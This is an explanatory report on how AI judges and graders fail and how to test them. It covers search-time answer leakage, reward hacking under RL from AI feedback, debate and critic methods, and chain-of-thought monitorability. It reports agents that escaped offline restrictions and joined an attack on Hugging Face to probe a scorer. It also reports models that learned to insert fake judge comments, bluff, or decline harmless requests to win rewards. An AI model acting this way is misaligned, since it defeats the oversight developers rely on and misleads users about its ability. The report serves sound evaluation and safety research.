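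On Terminal Bench, a model acted as the solver, but honest passes still fell by 11 percentage points. In one task, the new tests compared part of a calculation with a reference and rejected valid programs that used a slightly different formula. Some of the other lost passes may have been faulty solutions that the old tests had let through. The loop also can't repair every task. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but on the test machine the final state looks the same after an ordinary deletion. To check for the overwriting, the judge would need a record of the agent's commands.

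### Answers on the web and in training data

Many benchmarks are public, and an agent that can search the web may find the questions together with their answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), using six sets of mostly medical exam questions. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open system whose searches they could inspect in full. On MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, the agent opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 24% of about 2,100 questions. On the other five, the share was 1% to 8%. The model that detected these cases missed about one in six when checked against human labels, so the true shares may be slightly higher.

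The amount of leakage also depends on the agent. On MedQA, Tongyi opened pages containing the question and answer for less than 3% of questions, while Gemini Deep Research did so for 60 of 100.

Wang and colleagues report that leakage raises scores by up to 4%. This matches a result on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The agent got 24.8% right overall but 20.8% on questions for which its searches returned no suspicious sites. However, it found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most two points to its overall score. Questions with and without suspicious sites may also differ in difficulty. On MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on questions without suspicious sites than it did overall.

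MedMCQA allows a more direct estimate. The agent got 97.5% right in the main group of questions where it found the answer, compared with 84.4% where it found a suspicious site but neither the question nor the answer. If the leaked answers caused this 13-point gap, they added about 3 points to the overall score, because the gap applies to 24% of the questions. Searching the web raised the overall score by 15 points, so most of the improvement would have come from something else.

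One sign of this leak is that the agent opens a page that repeats the question's wording and then abruptly changes its answer. Blocking the sites that host benchmarks isn't enough, because study sites and forums have copies of the questions. Wang and colleagues recommend isolated machines, open search logs, and private or newly written questions. Isolation can be inconvenient because some tasks need the internet. CAISI let agents go online to install software for SWE-bench Verified, and on two tasks o3 used the connection to read a later version of the code it was meant to fix.

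If the answer was in the agent's training data, the search log will show no sign of it. The agent may reveal its knowledge by using details that aren't in the task, as GPT-5.2 did when it recalled a parameter from release notes. A lower score on new questions of similar difficulty is also a sign. Isolation doesn't help with this problem, but using questions written after the agent was trained does.

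### The Hugging Face incident

Agents may also look for information about the judge itself. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which its agents were supposed to stay offline and work separately. They got around both restrictions, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This finding about motive is somewhat uncertain because METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

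OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but it also describes their interest in the scorer. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they had read about the benchmark online and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Agents can therefore target a standard because it is secret, especially when they can't do the task. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

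### What a rejection reveals

Feedback can leak the answer even when the agent's machine is isolated. Suppose a question has four options and the agent can only guess. The judge has the answer, grades every attempt correctly and replies only "right" or "wrong". If the agent never repeats a rejected guess, it passes 25% of the time with one attempt, 50% with two, 75% with three and 100% with four.

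Even if the judge never accepts a wrong answer, an agent that can retry after each rejection can find the right one by elimination. This is fine for a user who only wants the right answer, but the pass rate no longer measures what the agent knows. On 100 four-option questions, an agent that knows 60 answers and guesses the rest will score 70 on average with one attempt and 90 with three. A score that rises with the number of attempts but drops again on new questions is the sign of this leak. The designer can prevent it by counting only the first attempt or by changing the question after each rejection.

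More helpful feedback reveals the judge's answer faster. Suppose the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. If the feedback is only "wrong", an agent that is guessing has a 1% chance of passing within ten attempts. If the feedback is "too high" or "too low", the agent can halve the range each time and is certain to pass within ten. The same feedback would also help an agent that had tried to solve the problem and made an arithmetic mistake, and a designer can't give it to that agent without also giving it to the one that is guessing.

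### Reusing a hidden test set

Statisticians have studied this problem in holdout sets, data reserved for checking conclusions drawn from other data. The first check is fair, but if an analyst uses the result to decide what to try next, later conclusions may fit the holdout set by chance.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrate this with 20,000 random records. Each record has 10,000 variables and one of two labels, assigned at random with equal odds, so no method can really predict the labels more than 50% of the time. The analyst looks for variables that seem to predict the label in half of the records, checks each one on the other half (the holdout set), and keeps those that agree. About 500 variables survive by chance. A simple vote among 500 such variables appears to be over 63% accurate on both halves. Every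 answer from the holdout set was true, as in the four-option example, but the analyst used those answers to choose the variables for the vote being tested.

Their theory limits how much feedback can help the agent pass. Suppose any answer fixed in advance would pass with probability at most β, and the feedback so far could have taken N forms. The probability of passing after using the feedback is then at most Nβ. In the four-option example, β is 1/4. Before the third attempt, the feedback can take three forms: right, wrong then right, or wrong twice. The limit is therefore 3 × 1/4 = 75%, which is exactly the agent's chance of passing within three attempts.

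Written comments can take so many forms that this limit is useless. The designer has no guarantee that a comment won't reveal the answer, though not every comment does.

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which answers the analyst's questions like this:

1. It compares the result on the analyst's data with the result on the holdout set.
2. If the two are close, it returns the result from the analyst's own data. The analyst learns only that the result held up.
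3. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with some random noise and takes one unit from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The cut-off for "close" is also noisy. In the experiment with random labels, this method kept the reported accuracy near the true accuracy. The number of questions it can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the results differ grows no faster than roughly the square of that size.

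A judge can't copy the whole method. Noise does little harm to an average over 10,000 records, but adding it to a verdict on a single answer can make that verdict wrong. The theory also assumes that the holdout set is a random sample, which a list of criteria usually isn't. But a judge can still limit how much its answers reveal and how many it gives. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter version of the method that answers only yes or no. It suggests that scientists explore freely on one set of data and use the protected set only to confirm a result before publication.

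The same division would make it easier to give the agent useful comments while keeping the final tests secret. One judge could comment in detail using one set of tests, and another could give a single pass or fail using tests that the agent has had no feedback on. The agent would still get help with its mistakes, and the comments could reveal the final tests only if the two sets overlapped.

### Random tests over many rounds

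Unpredictable checks give the agent a reason to do all of its work well, but repeated draws gradually reveal the list they come from. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with a game between an evaluator and a company that develops a model. The evaluator wants the model to do well on every task that matters to society, weighted by importance, while the developer wants only a high published score. Each knows some of the tasks, but the developer doesn't know which ones the evaluator knows. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer trains its model, and the evaluator then draws the tasks.

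Truong and colleagues first prove that if the evaluator's list is incomplete, no fixed, published selection of tasks can guarantee the best model. An important task could always fall outside the selection, and the developer would have no reason to train for it.

Suppose instead that the evaluator draws one task at random from a private list. The developer then does best by preparing for each task according to how likely it thinks that task is to appear. The loss to society is at most 4B × TV, where B is the largest possible difference in score between two models on any task. TV measures how far the developer's expectations are from the tasks' real importance, from 0 (a perfect match, and so no loss) to 1 (no overlap).

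This can work even for tasks that the evaluator has never thought of, because the developer can't rule them out. But it depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator knows. A developer who correctly guesses that all the tests are in English has little reason to train for other languages. The limit is also loose. The loss can't exceed B in any case, so the theorem gives no useful limit once TV is above 1/4.

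Now suppose the evaluator repeats the test, revealing k tasks each round. If the developer's expectations match the tasks' importance at the start, the loss after t rounds is at most

4B × kt / (kt + |F|),

where |F| is the total number of tasks. With 400 tasks and one revealed per round, the limit after 20 rounds is 0.19B. With ten per round it is 1.33B, which is no limit at all. However, a score based on one task is very noisy, and its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. The evaluator therefore has to choose between steady scores and a list that stays secret for longer.

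The formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the loss grows this way. In a simulation of the game with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test for language models, the evaluator began with tasks covering four of eight skills. When the evaluator never corrected its list, the loss grew each round, and faster when it revealed more tasks. When it kept finding and filling gaps, the loss rose at first and then fell.

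Drawing a judge's new checks from the same list will therefore not work indefinitely. The designer has to add checks as users report failures that the judge missed, which may be slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. They also acknowledge that a developer's beliefs cannot always be measured and that private tests are harder for outsiders to audit.

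### Should the agent see the criteria?

The designer can give the agent the judge's criteria, as Anthropic did in its design experiments. If the agent then works to satisfy the criteria instead of doing the task, its work will meet every criterion but have faults that the criteria don't mention. Removing the criteria from the agent's prompt stops it from learning them this way, but there is a strong case for keeping them there.

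An agent can't aim at a standard it hasn't been told about. When the tests in SWE-bench Verified required details missing from the task description, a failure was weak evidence of the agent's ability. Hiding the standard can also waste work, as it did with the research brief on car charging, where the judge's comments revealed the hidden requirement anyway.

One argument against showing the agent the list is that no list is complete. The result on published selections also applies, because an agent that knows exactly what the judge will score has no incentive to do anything else well. The wording can have side effects too. A phrase about museum quality, for example, pushed Anthropic's web pages towards one look.

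The designer can avoid much of this conflict by separating requirements from checks. Knowing a requirement, such as "popping an empty stack must raise an error", helps the agent write a better program, while knowing the exact series of operations in a hidden test helps it only to pass. The designer can show the agent all the requirements and hide the test inputs, the reference answers and the choice of what to sample. Every hidden check should follow from something the agent has been told. The test that depended on a function called `get_annotation` breaks this rule because that name wasn't in any requirement.

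Some criteria need rewriting before the agent sees them. An agent can satisfy "cites at least five sources" by adding sources it doesn't need. "Every main claim has a source that supports it" is harder to satisfy without doing the research.

The one good reason to hide a requirement is to find out whether the agent would think of it unprompted. A company might want to know, for example, whether a programming agent considers empty stacks. The hidden requirement should be one that a competent person would infer from the task, and the designer should count only the first attempt, because the first rejection may reveal the requirement.

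## What happens when the agent is trained on the judge's verdicts?

An agent trained on the judge's verdicts learns the judge's criteria even when they are left out of its prompt. Over thousands of verdicts, it becomes more likely to write whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers that the judge accepts by mistake. Unlike the leaks in files, web pages and comments, this one needs only the reward, not text the agent can read.

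### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

Reinforcement learning on verdicts repeats a short cycle:

1. **Sample.** The agent writes several answers to each question.
2. **Score.** The judge gives each answer a reward.
3. **Reinforce.** The training program adjusts the agent's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.
4. **Repeat.** The adjusted agent writes new answers.

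Suppose 60% of an agent's answers are right and 39% are wrong in ordinary ways. The last 1% are wrong too, but their confident style always wins the judge over. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the ordinary wrong ones. As a simple model of reinforcement, let the share of each kind in the next round be proportional to its present share times its acceptance rate. After t rounds, the shares are in the proportion

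0.60 × 0.9ᵗ : 0.39 × 0.1ᵗ : 0.01 × 1ᵗ.

| Round | Right | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, always accepted | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 59% |
| 3 | 98% | 0.1% | 2% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 90% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% | 12% | 91% |
| 40 | 47% | 0% | 53% | 95% |
| 60 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 99% |

Accuracy rises quickly at first because the judge can detect most of the agent's errors. Accuracy then falls, while the pass rate keeps rising. The judge never changes, but its false acceptance rate rises from 12% at the start to 97% by round 3 because almost all the remaining errors are ones it can't detect.

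The bad style takes over because the judge wrongly rejects some right answers, which makes the style a more reliable way to earn the reward than being right. If the judge accepted every right answer, the bad style would level off at under 2% of answers.

Training programs often score each answer relative to the others for the same question, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. An accepted answer gets a weight of 1 in training if the judge accepts four of eight answers, but about 2.6 if it is the only one accepted. A mistaken acceptance therefore has the most influence on questions that the agent otherwise always fails.

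### Debate at Google DeepMind

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw the same rise and fall in real training, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's verdicts supply the reward. The agent was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which they trained on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights they never updated. It assessed each solution eight times, and the agent's reward was the share of verdicts in the solution's favour. The researchers had the correct answers but used them as the reward in only one comparison run.

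When the reward came from the judge alone, it kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The agent had learned to sound authoritative, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments written as if by someone else, such as the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

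Debate adds a critic, which reads the solution and argues that it is wrong. The judge reads the solution and the critic's argument before voting. If six of the eight votes favour the agent, the agent earns a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so one's reward rises only when the other's falls. The same model serves as agent and critic under different prompts, and training updates its weights for both roles.

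| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.74% |
| Correct answers | 77.30% |

Debate, at 74.74%, therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone (72.63%) and training on correct answers (77.30%), a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. The more useful result is that accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. The 72.63% was the peak of judge-only runs that then got worse, and a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop.

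Some of the delay in reward hacking may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only about half of each batch on solutions.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, report that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded for objecting.

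Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, since a developer would keep only the agent's first solution after training. But a lie still does harm if it gets a correct solution rejected, because false rejections help bad habits spread.

In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its chain of thought and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, sometimes inventing quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the agent answer the critic restored accuracy to nearly the level of debate with the normal judge.

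Several other ideas failed. Reward hacking began sooner when the judge compared two solutions instead of reading one. In preliminary runs, using a critic that did not train with the agent was no better than using none. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the agent became more accurate but the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections. The model in that study had nearly mastered its problems before training, which may explain the difference. Neither study shows whether debate works on tasks without a definite answer, where developers most need it.

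### Judges that reason first

Some tasks, such as creative writing, have no correct answers to measure the agent against. For these tasks, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and had it score answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores, some with written reasoning and some without. They then used these smaller judges to train three small agents, and had gpt-oss-120b score the agents' work.

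The table shows how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b before the judge trained any agent, alongside the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the trained agents at the end. An agreement score of 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Final scores of the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained only on scores | 86.0 | Low |
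| 4 billion, reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Agreement did not predict the outcome. The agents earned nearly full marks from the judges that trained them, but all the judges without reasoning led to reward hacking. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the hacking and allowed a higher peak, but they didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

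With the two judges in the bottom rows, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply. The best-scoring agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to decline harmless requests and add text that persuaded judges this was right. The scores alone looked like success, and the researchers discovered the behavior only when they read the answers. It was consistent across the 100 or so they inspected.

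The trick also worked on a second judge, GPT-4.1, though both judges are OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 is the judge in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares each answer with a baseline model's. The small agent scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for o3. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to target the trick, but the model still gave high marks to answers that used it.

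The judges that led to high scores had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. They probably picked up its weaknesses along with its standards, so an agent that could fool the small judge could also fool gpt-oss-120b. If so, reasoning in this experiment made the agent's tricks effective against the model that was supposed to detect them, instead of preventing reward hacking.

### A judge with the reference answer

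A model can learn to fool a judge even when the judge has a reference answer, which should make wrong answers easier to spot. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes one such case. In one of 16 training runs, Qwen3-4B was trained only on general-knowledge questions, and GPT-4o judged its answers by comparing them with reference answers. After about 400 steps, the share of its answers that GPT-4o judged correct on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

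The model had not learned the facts. At the end of training, Su took the model's answers to 150 SimpleQA questions and searched them for the reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 47 of the 150 (31.3%), but only 6.7% of the 150 contained the reference answer. (The post's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the accepted answers, but its table shows it is a share of all 150.) About 40 of the 47 accepted answers, or 85%, did not contain it. Su doesn't explain why GPT-4o accepted so many fewer answers in this sample than on the training curve.

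The agent's answers had become longer, with headings, bullet points and sections of invented context. To test whether this format made the judge accept more answers, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from several models without changing their content. Acceptance rose by 7 to 13 percentage points for models that had not learned to write this way. For the one that had, it rose by 10 points on SimpleQA and fell by 4 on the questions it had trained on. Some of the gains might come from corrections GPT-4o made while reformatting, which the post doesn't rule out.

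Repeating the judgment did not help. When GPT-4o judged the same answers five times, it gave 95 to 97% of them the same grade every time, so most of its mistakes were not due to chance.

Su then replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line prompt to check whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. This is encouraging, but the old prompt had failed in only one of 16 runs. If the new one failed equally often, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 46 runs. The post doesn't include the number of runs that followed.

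### Training the judge and the agent together

These judges stayed the same while the agent learned. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) also trained the judge in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a system that writes mathematical proofs. The judge, which they call a verifier, checks the proofs without a reference solution.

A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and give it a score. If its reply followed the required format, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematician's score and s′ was the verifier's.

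Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof the right score gets the full reward even if the faults it lists don't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second-level judge, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the listed faults are in the proof and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's old reward by the meta-verifier's rating to get its new reward.

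The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it.

The agent came next. At first, when it had to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues rewarded it for both parts:

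reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment).

The accuracy term is the product of the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment and 1 minus the difference between the agent's score for its proof and the verifier's score. The table gives the total reward when the meta-verifier's rating is 1.

| Verifier's score | Agent's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
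| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent with a bad proof gets a higher reward if it admits the proof is bad, and a higher one still if it repairs the proof before submitting it. But the formula measures honesty by agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal error and the agent reports it, the agent's reward falls by 0.24, from the first row to the second.

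For the hardest problems, the final system started with 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and used the criticisms to improve them over up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's verdicts. But the system used a great deal of computation, and the results don't show how much the self-assessment reward contributed.

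### Does joint training weaken independence?

In DeepSeekMath-V2, the agent began each round of training from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier began from a model that combined the skills of writing and checking proofs, and at the end a single model did both.

This probably makes the errors of the two roles more alike, and repeated checks can't fully compensate. If each check independently had a 90% chance of missing a flaw, all 64 would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the model can't recognise the flaw at all, 64 checks are no better than one. The experts' grades suggest that such flaws were rare in these competition proofs. However, Shao and colleagues did not test for own-error dependence, which would mean checking whether the verifier accepted its own model's errors more often than another model's.

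The training labels matter as much as the weights. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced human scores for new proofs with automatic ones. The system ran the verifier many times and kept its lowest score if the meta-verifier confirmed the faults behind it. If no check found a real fault, the proof counted as correct. They report that these labels matched experts' judgments well. But if every check missed a flaw, the proof would be labeled correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept that flaw.

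A fixed judge has the opposite problem, since the agent's work drifts away from the examples the judge learned from. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) analyse this drift for judges that check reasoning one step at a time. In one of their constructions, the judge wrongly rejects a correct step, so the agent takes a different route. That route contains a hidden error of a kind almost absent from the judge's training data, and the judge accepts it. They prove that a judge that learns only from an expert's past exchanges with the agent can accept far more wrong steps than one that gets corrections on the exchanges its own verdicts lead to.

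This method requires either someone who knows which steps are right or a set of correct solutions. So a judge can train alongside the agent and keep some independence if its corrections come from outside both of them. Giving the judge and the agent separate weights would also help, but it would use more memory.

### Critics whose objections need confirmation

A debate critic is rewarded for convincing the judge, so it can be rewarded for a false criticism that the judge believes. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes that incentive. Its critic reads the agent's work and names one thing that is likely to be wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An external validator then checks that one point. If the validator finds an error there, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the agent gets 0; otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

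For eight-sentence biographies, the validator was a program that checks claims against Wikipedia. With Qwen3-8B in both roles, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. A fixed reward model, which scores the text without checking anything, gave 72.3%.

The researchers then removed parts of the system, using the smaller Qwen3-4B:

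| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator replaced by random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Critic frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained with the agent | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Training on random verdicts made the agent slightly worse, so the benefit depends on the validator. The agent trained with the frozen critic had the highest share of correct facts, but partly because it had learned to write fewer facts. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. Some decline is expected because a better agent makes fewer errors, but the trained critic stayed above 39% while facing an agent that ended up slightly better.

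This method is limited to claims that a program can check, such as dates. No program can confirm that a biography gives a fair picture of someone's life. Debate can deal with such questions, although its critic may win by bluffing.

A designer can also keep the model judge and let simple rules override it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes this approach for systems that improve an agent by rewriting its prompt instead of changing its weights. The same cycle occurs in these systems. In one case, the judge's approval of the agent's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt told the agent to use vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

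In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, ordinary code limits how much each rewrite may change the prompt and checks that the new prompt still produces output in the agreed format. The judge can't reverse a rejection. Over about 50 rounds, the safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes, six of them because the pass rate had fallen. That count is slightly too high because it includes a change that, according to another part of the paper, only a human review caught. Rules like these can't distinguish a good explanation from one that merely uses the right words, so they are better at catching changes that break something than changes that are merely persuasive.

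### Why developers keep the chain of thought out of the reward

The judge in Google DeepMind's experiments read the agent's finished solution but not its chain of thought. A developer might want the judge to read both, so that it could lower the reward if the chain of thought revealed that the agent had taken a forbidden shortcut.

The agent can recover the lost reward by giving up the shortcut, or by still taking it but changing its reasoning to something the judge no longer flags. Both would earn the same reward, so the developer would no longer know what a harmless-looking chain of thought meant and couldn't rely on it to investigate a failure.

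OpenAI published guidelines for this kind of training in September 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises developers not to show automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning. It also advises them to clean up training tasks and have graders penalise attempts to exploit them, so that training doesn't reward those attempts. A grader that can't see the reasoning has to find them in the agent's actions and output.

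The aim is to protect monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, describes preserving the monitorability of the chain of thought as "a core goal of the research program".

Astra's model card, as quoted by The Stack, nevertheless reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI adds that its evidence that Astra could escape such monitoring comes largely from tests that instructed the model to try. It also says Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety restrictions. These statements don't establish why monitorability fell, so they can't show how much protection the rule about graders gives.

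Hiding the agent's reasoning from the grader removes the direct incentive to make it look good, but training can still shape the reasoning indirectly. When an answer earns a high reward, training usually also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, even if no grader has read it.

A developer can still have a separate monitor read the chain of thought, as long as the monitor's findings don't become a reward. The September guidelines recommend live monitoring that can alert a person and pause a run. If the monitor uncovers a faulty task, the developer can repair it without turning the findings into a reward. But deleting the flagged attempts and training on the rest would favour reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag, which is nearly the same as rewarding it.

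## How can a judge be tested before its verdicts are trusted?

A designer can look for most of these weaknesses in advance by giving the judge candidates already known to be right or wrong. The judge should run with the same model, prompt, evidence and software as it will in use, because changing any of these can change its error rates.

### Insert known errors

Software engineers have long checked their tests by planting bugs in a working program and counting how many the tests catch. They call this mutation testing, and *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) applies it to AI judges of software design diagrams. For a judge, the procedure is:

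1. Collect candidates that are known to be right.
2. Copy each one and change one thing that makes it wrong. Use several types of error, including the most harmful.
3. Make another copy with a harmless change, such as a different order of items.
4. Have the judge assess every version separately.
5. For each type of error, take the share of faulty copies that the judge rejects and subtract the share of their originals that it rejects.

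The subtraction prevents a judge that rejects everfrom scoring well. The result is J measured on matched pairs, so a score of 0 means the error made no difference to the verdicts. The harmless edits reveal whether a judge objects to any unfamiliar version. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses this design with correct programs, faulty copies and rewritten copies that still work.

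Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six open-weight judges on agents that order drugs and tests through electronic health records. The test included 416 faulty copies of correct runs. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. When they saw the full record, average J rose to 0.75. J was at least 0.83 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45 when the agent misreported a value from the record. In 9 of 40 passing verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge noted that a value contradicted the record but still passed the run. A clearer rule about what counts as a failure might prevent some of these errors.

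MedGemma's average score of 0.73 was close to the other judges' scores and did not reveal a dangerous weakness. MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges missed none.

The test also shows what share of the judge's warnings will be real. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real. At 5%, the figure would be 63%.

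### Scale AI's defect test

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, turns rubric items into small test programs where it can and leaves the rest to a model judge. Before using a new program, the company runs it on a defective piece of work and confirms that the score drops.

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is worth testing a judge first. The researchers had coding models write 603 grading programs, all of which gave the reference answers full marks. They then changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 office tasks. None of the 38 graders failed its altered document, and 25 still gave full marks. The other 13 detected the error, but it was one item among many in a weighted average, so the score fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%.

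A model judge that averages its scores across a rubric would dilute a serious error in the same way. Shi and colleagues recommend making the key facts a separate pass-or-fail requirement, so that a wrong headline figure fails the whole document.

### How many errors are enough?

Suppose a judge catches all 59 errors inserted to test it. If it missed 5% of such errors, the chance of catching 59 in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. In general, catching all of n errors gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. For a bound of 1%, the judge must catch all of 299 errors. If the judge misses one error, the designer needs 93 in total to support the 5% bound.

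The same reasoning applies to correct candidates. In Mohammadi's customer-support test, the larger judge rejected none of 100 correct runs when it saw the full trace, but its actual rate of false rejections could still have been as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, 45% of its rejections would be mistakes.

The bound assumes that the errors are independent samples, and 59 versions of one mistake are not. Mohammadi inserted 50 invented promises using only four different sentences. The judge caught one sentence all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts combined. A test using only the sentence it always caught would have suggested that the judge reliably catches invented promises.

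The bound also holds only for errors like those inserted. Mohammadi had a model run the support desk 60 times, and a rule-based checker found 13 failures, all cases where the agent stopped too early. The judge caught 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 early stops that Mohammadi inserted. In the seven it missed, the agent's reply read as if it had resolved the case, while none of the inserted early stops included such a reply. Designers should therefore add the agent's own mistakes to the test as they find them.

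### Change only the accompanying text

To test whether a judge responds to claims about the work, the designer keeps each candidate the same and changes only the accompanying text. The judge runs with no text, a true log, a log that falsely reports success, a log that falsely reports failure, and irrelevant text of similar length. An earlier reviewer's verdict or the agent's explanation can replace the log. The designer then separately counts the wrong candidates that newly pass and the right ones that newly fail, because a single total would not distinguish a judge that has become stricter from one that has become more accurate.

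The test also needs to give the judge some identical inputs twice, because its verdicts may vary by chance. Ghafouri's judges repeated their verdict 93.4% of the time, so a text that changed 6% of verdicts might have had no effect. Scale AI's judge gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. In Xu's video test, false logs raised false acceptance by more than 60 percentage points in the open models, far more than this kind of chance variation.

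Here too, the designer should check each type of error separately. When Ghafouri added the agent's reasoning to the record, overall performance did not improve, and J for misreported values fell by 0.18.

### Use wrong answers from several models

To detect own-error dependence, the designer collects wrong answers from several models, including the judge's own, hides who wrote them, and has every model judge all of them. In this made-up example, two models judge each other's errors and their own:

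| | Wrong answers by A | Wrong answers by B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by judge A | 60% | 40% |
| Accepted by judge B | 50% | 55% |

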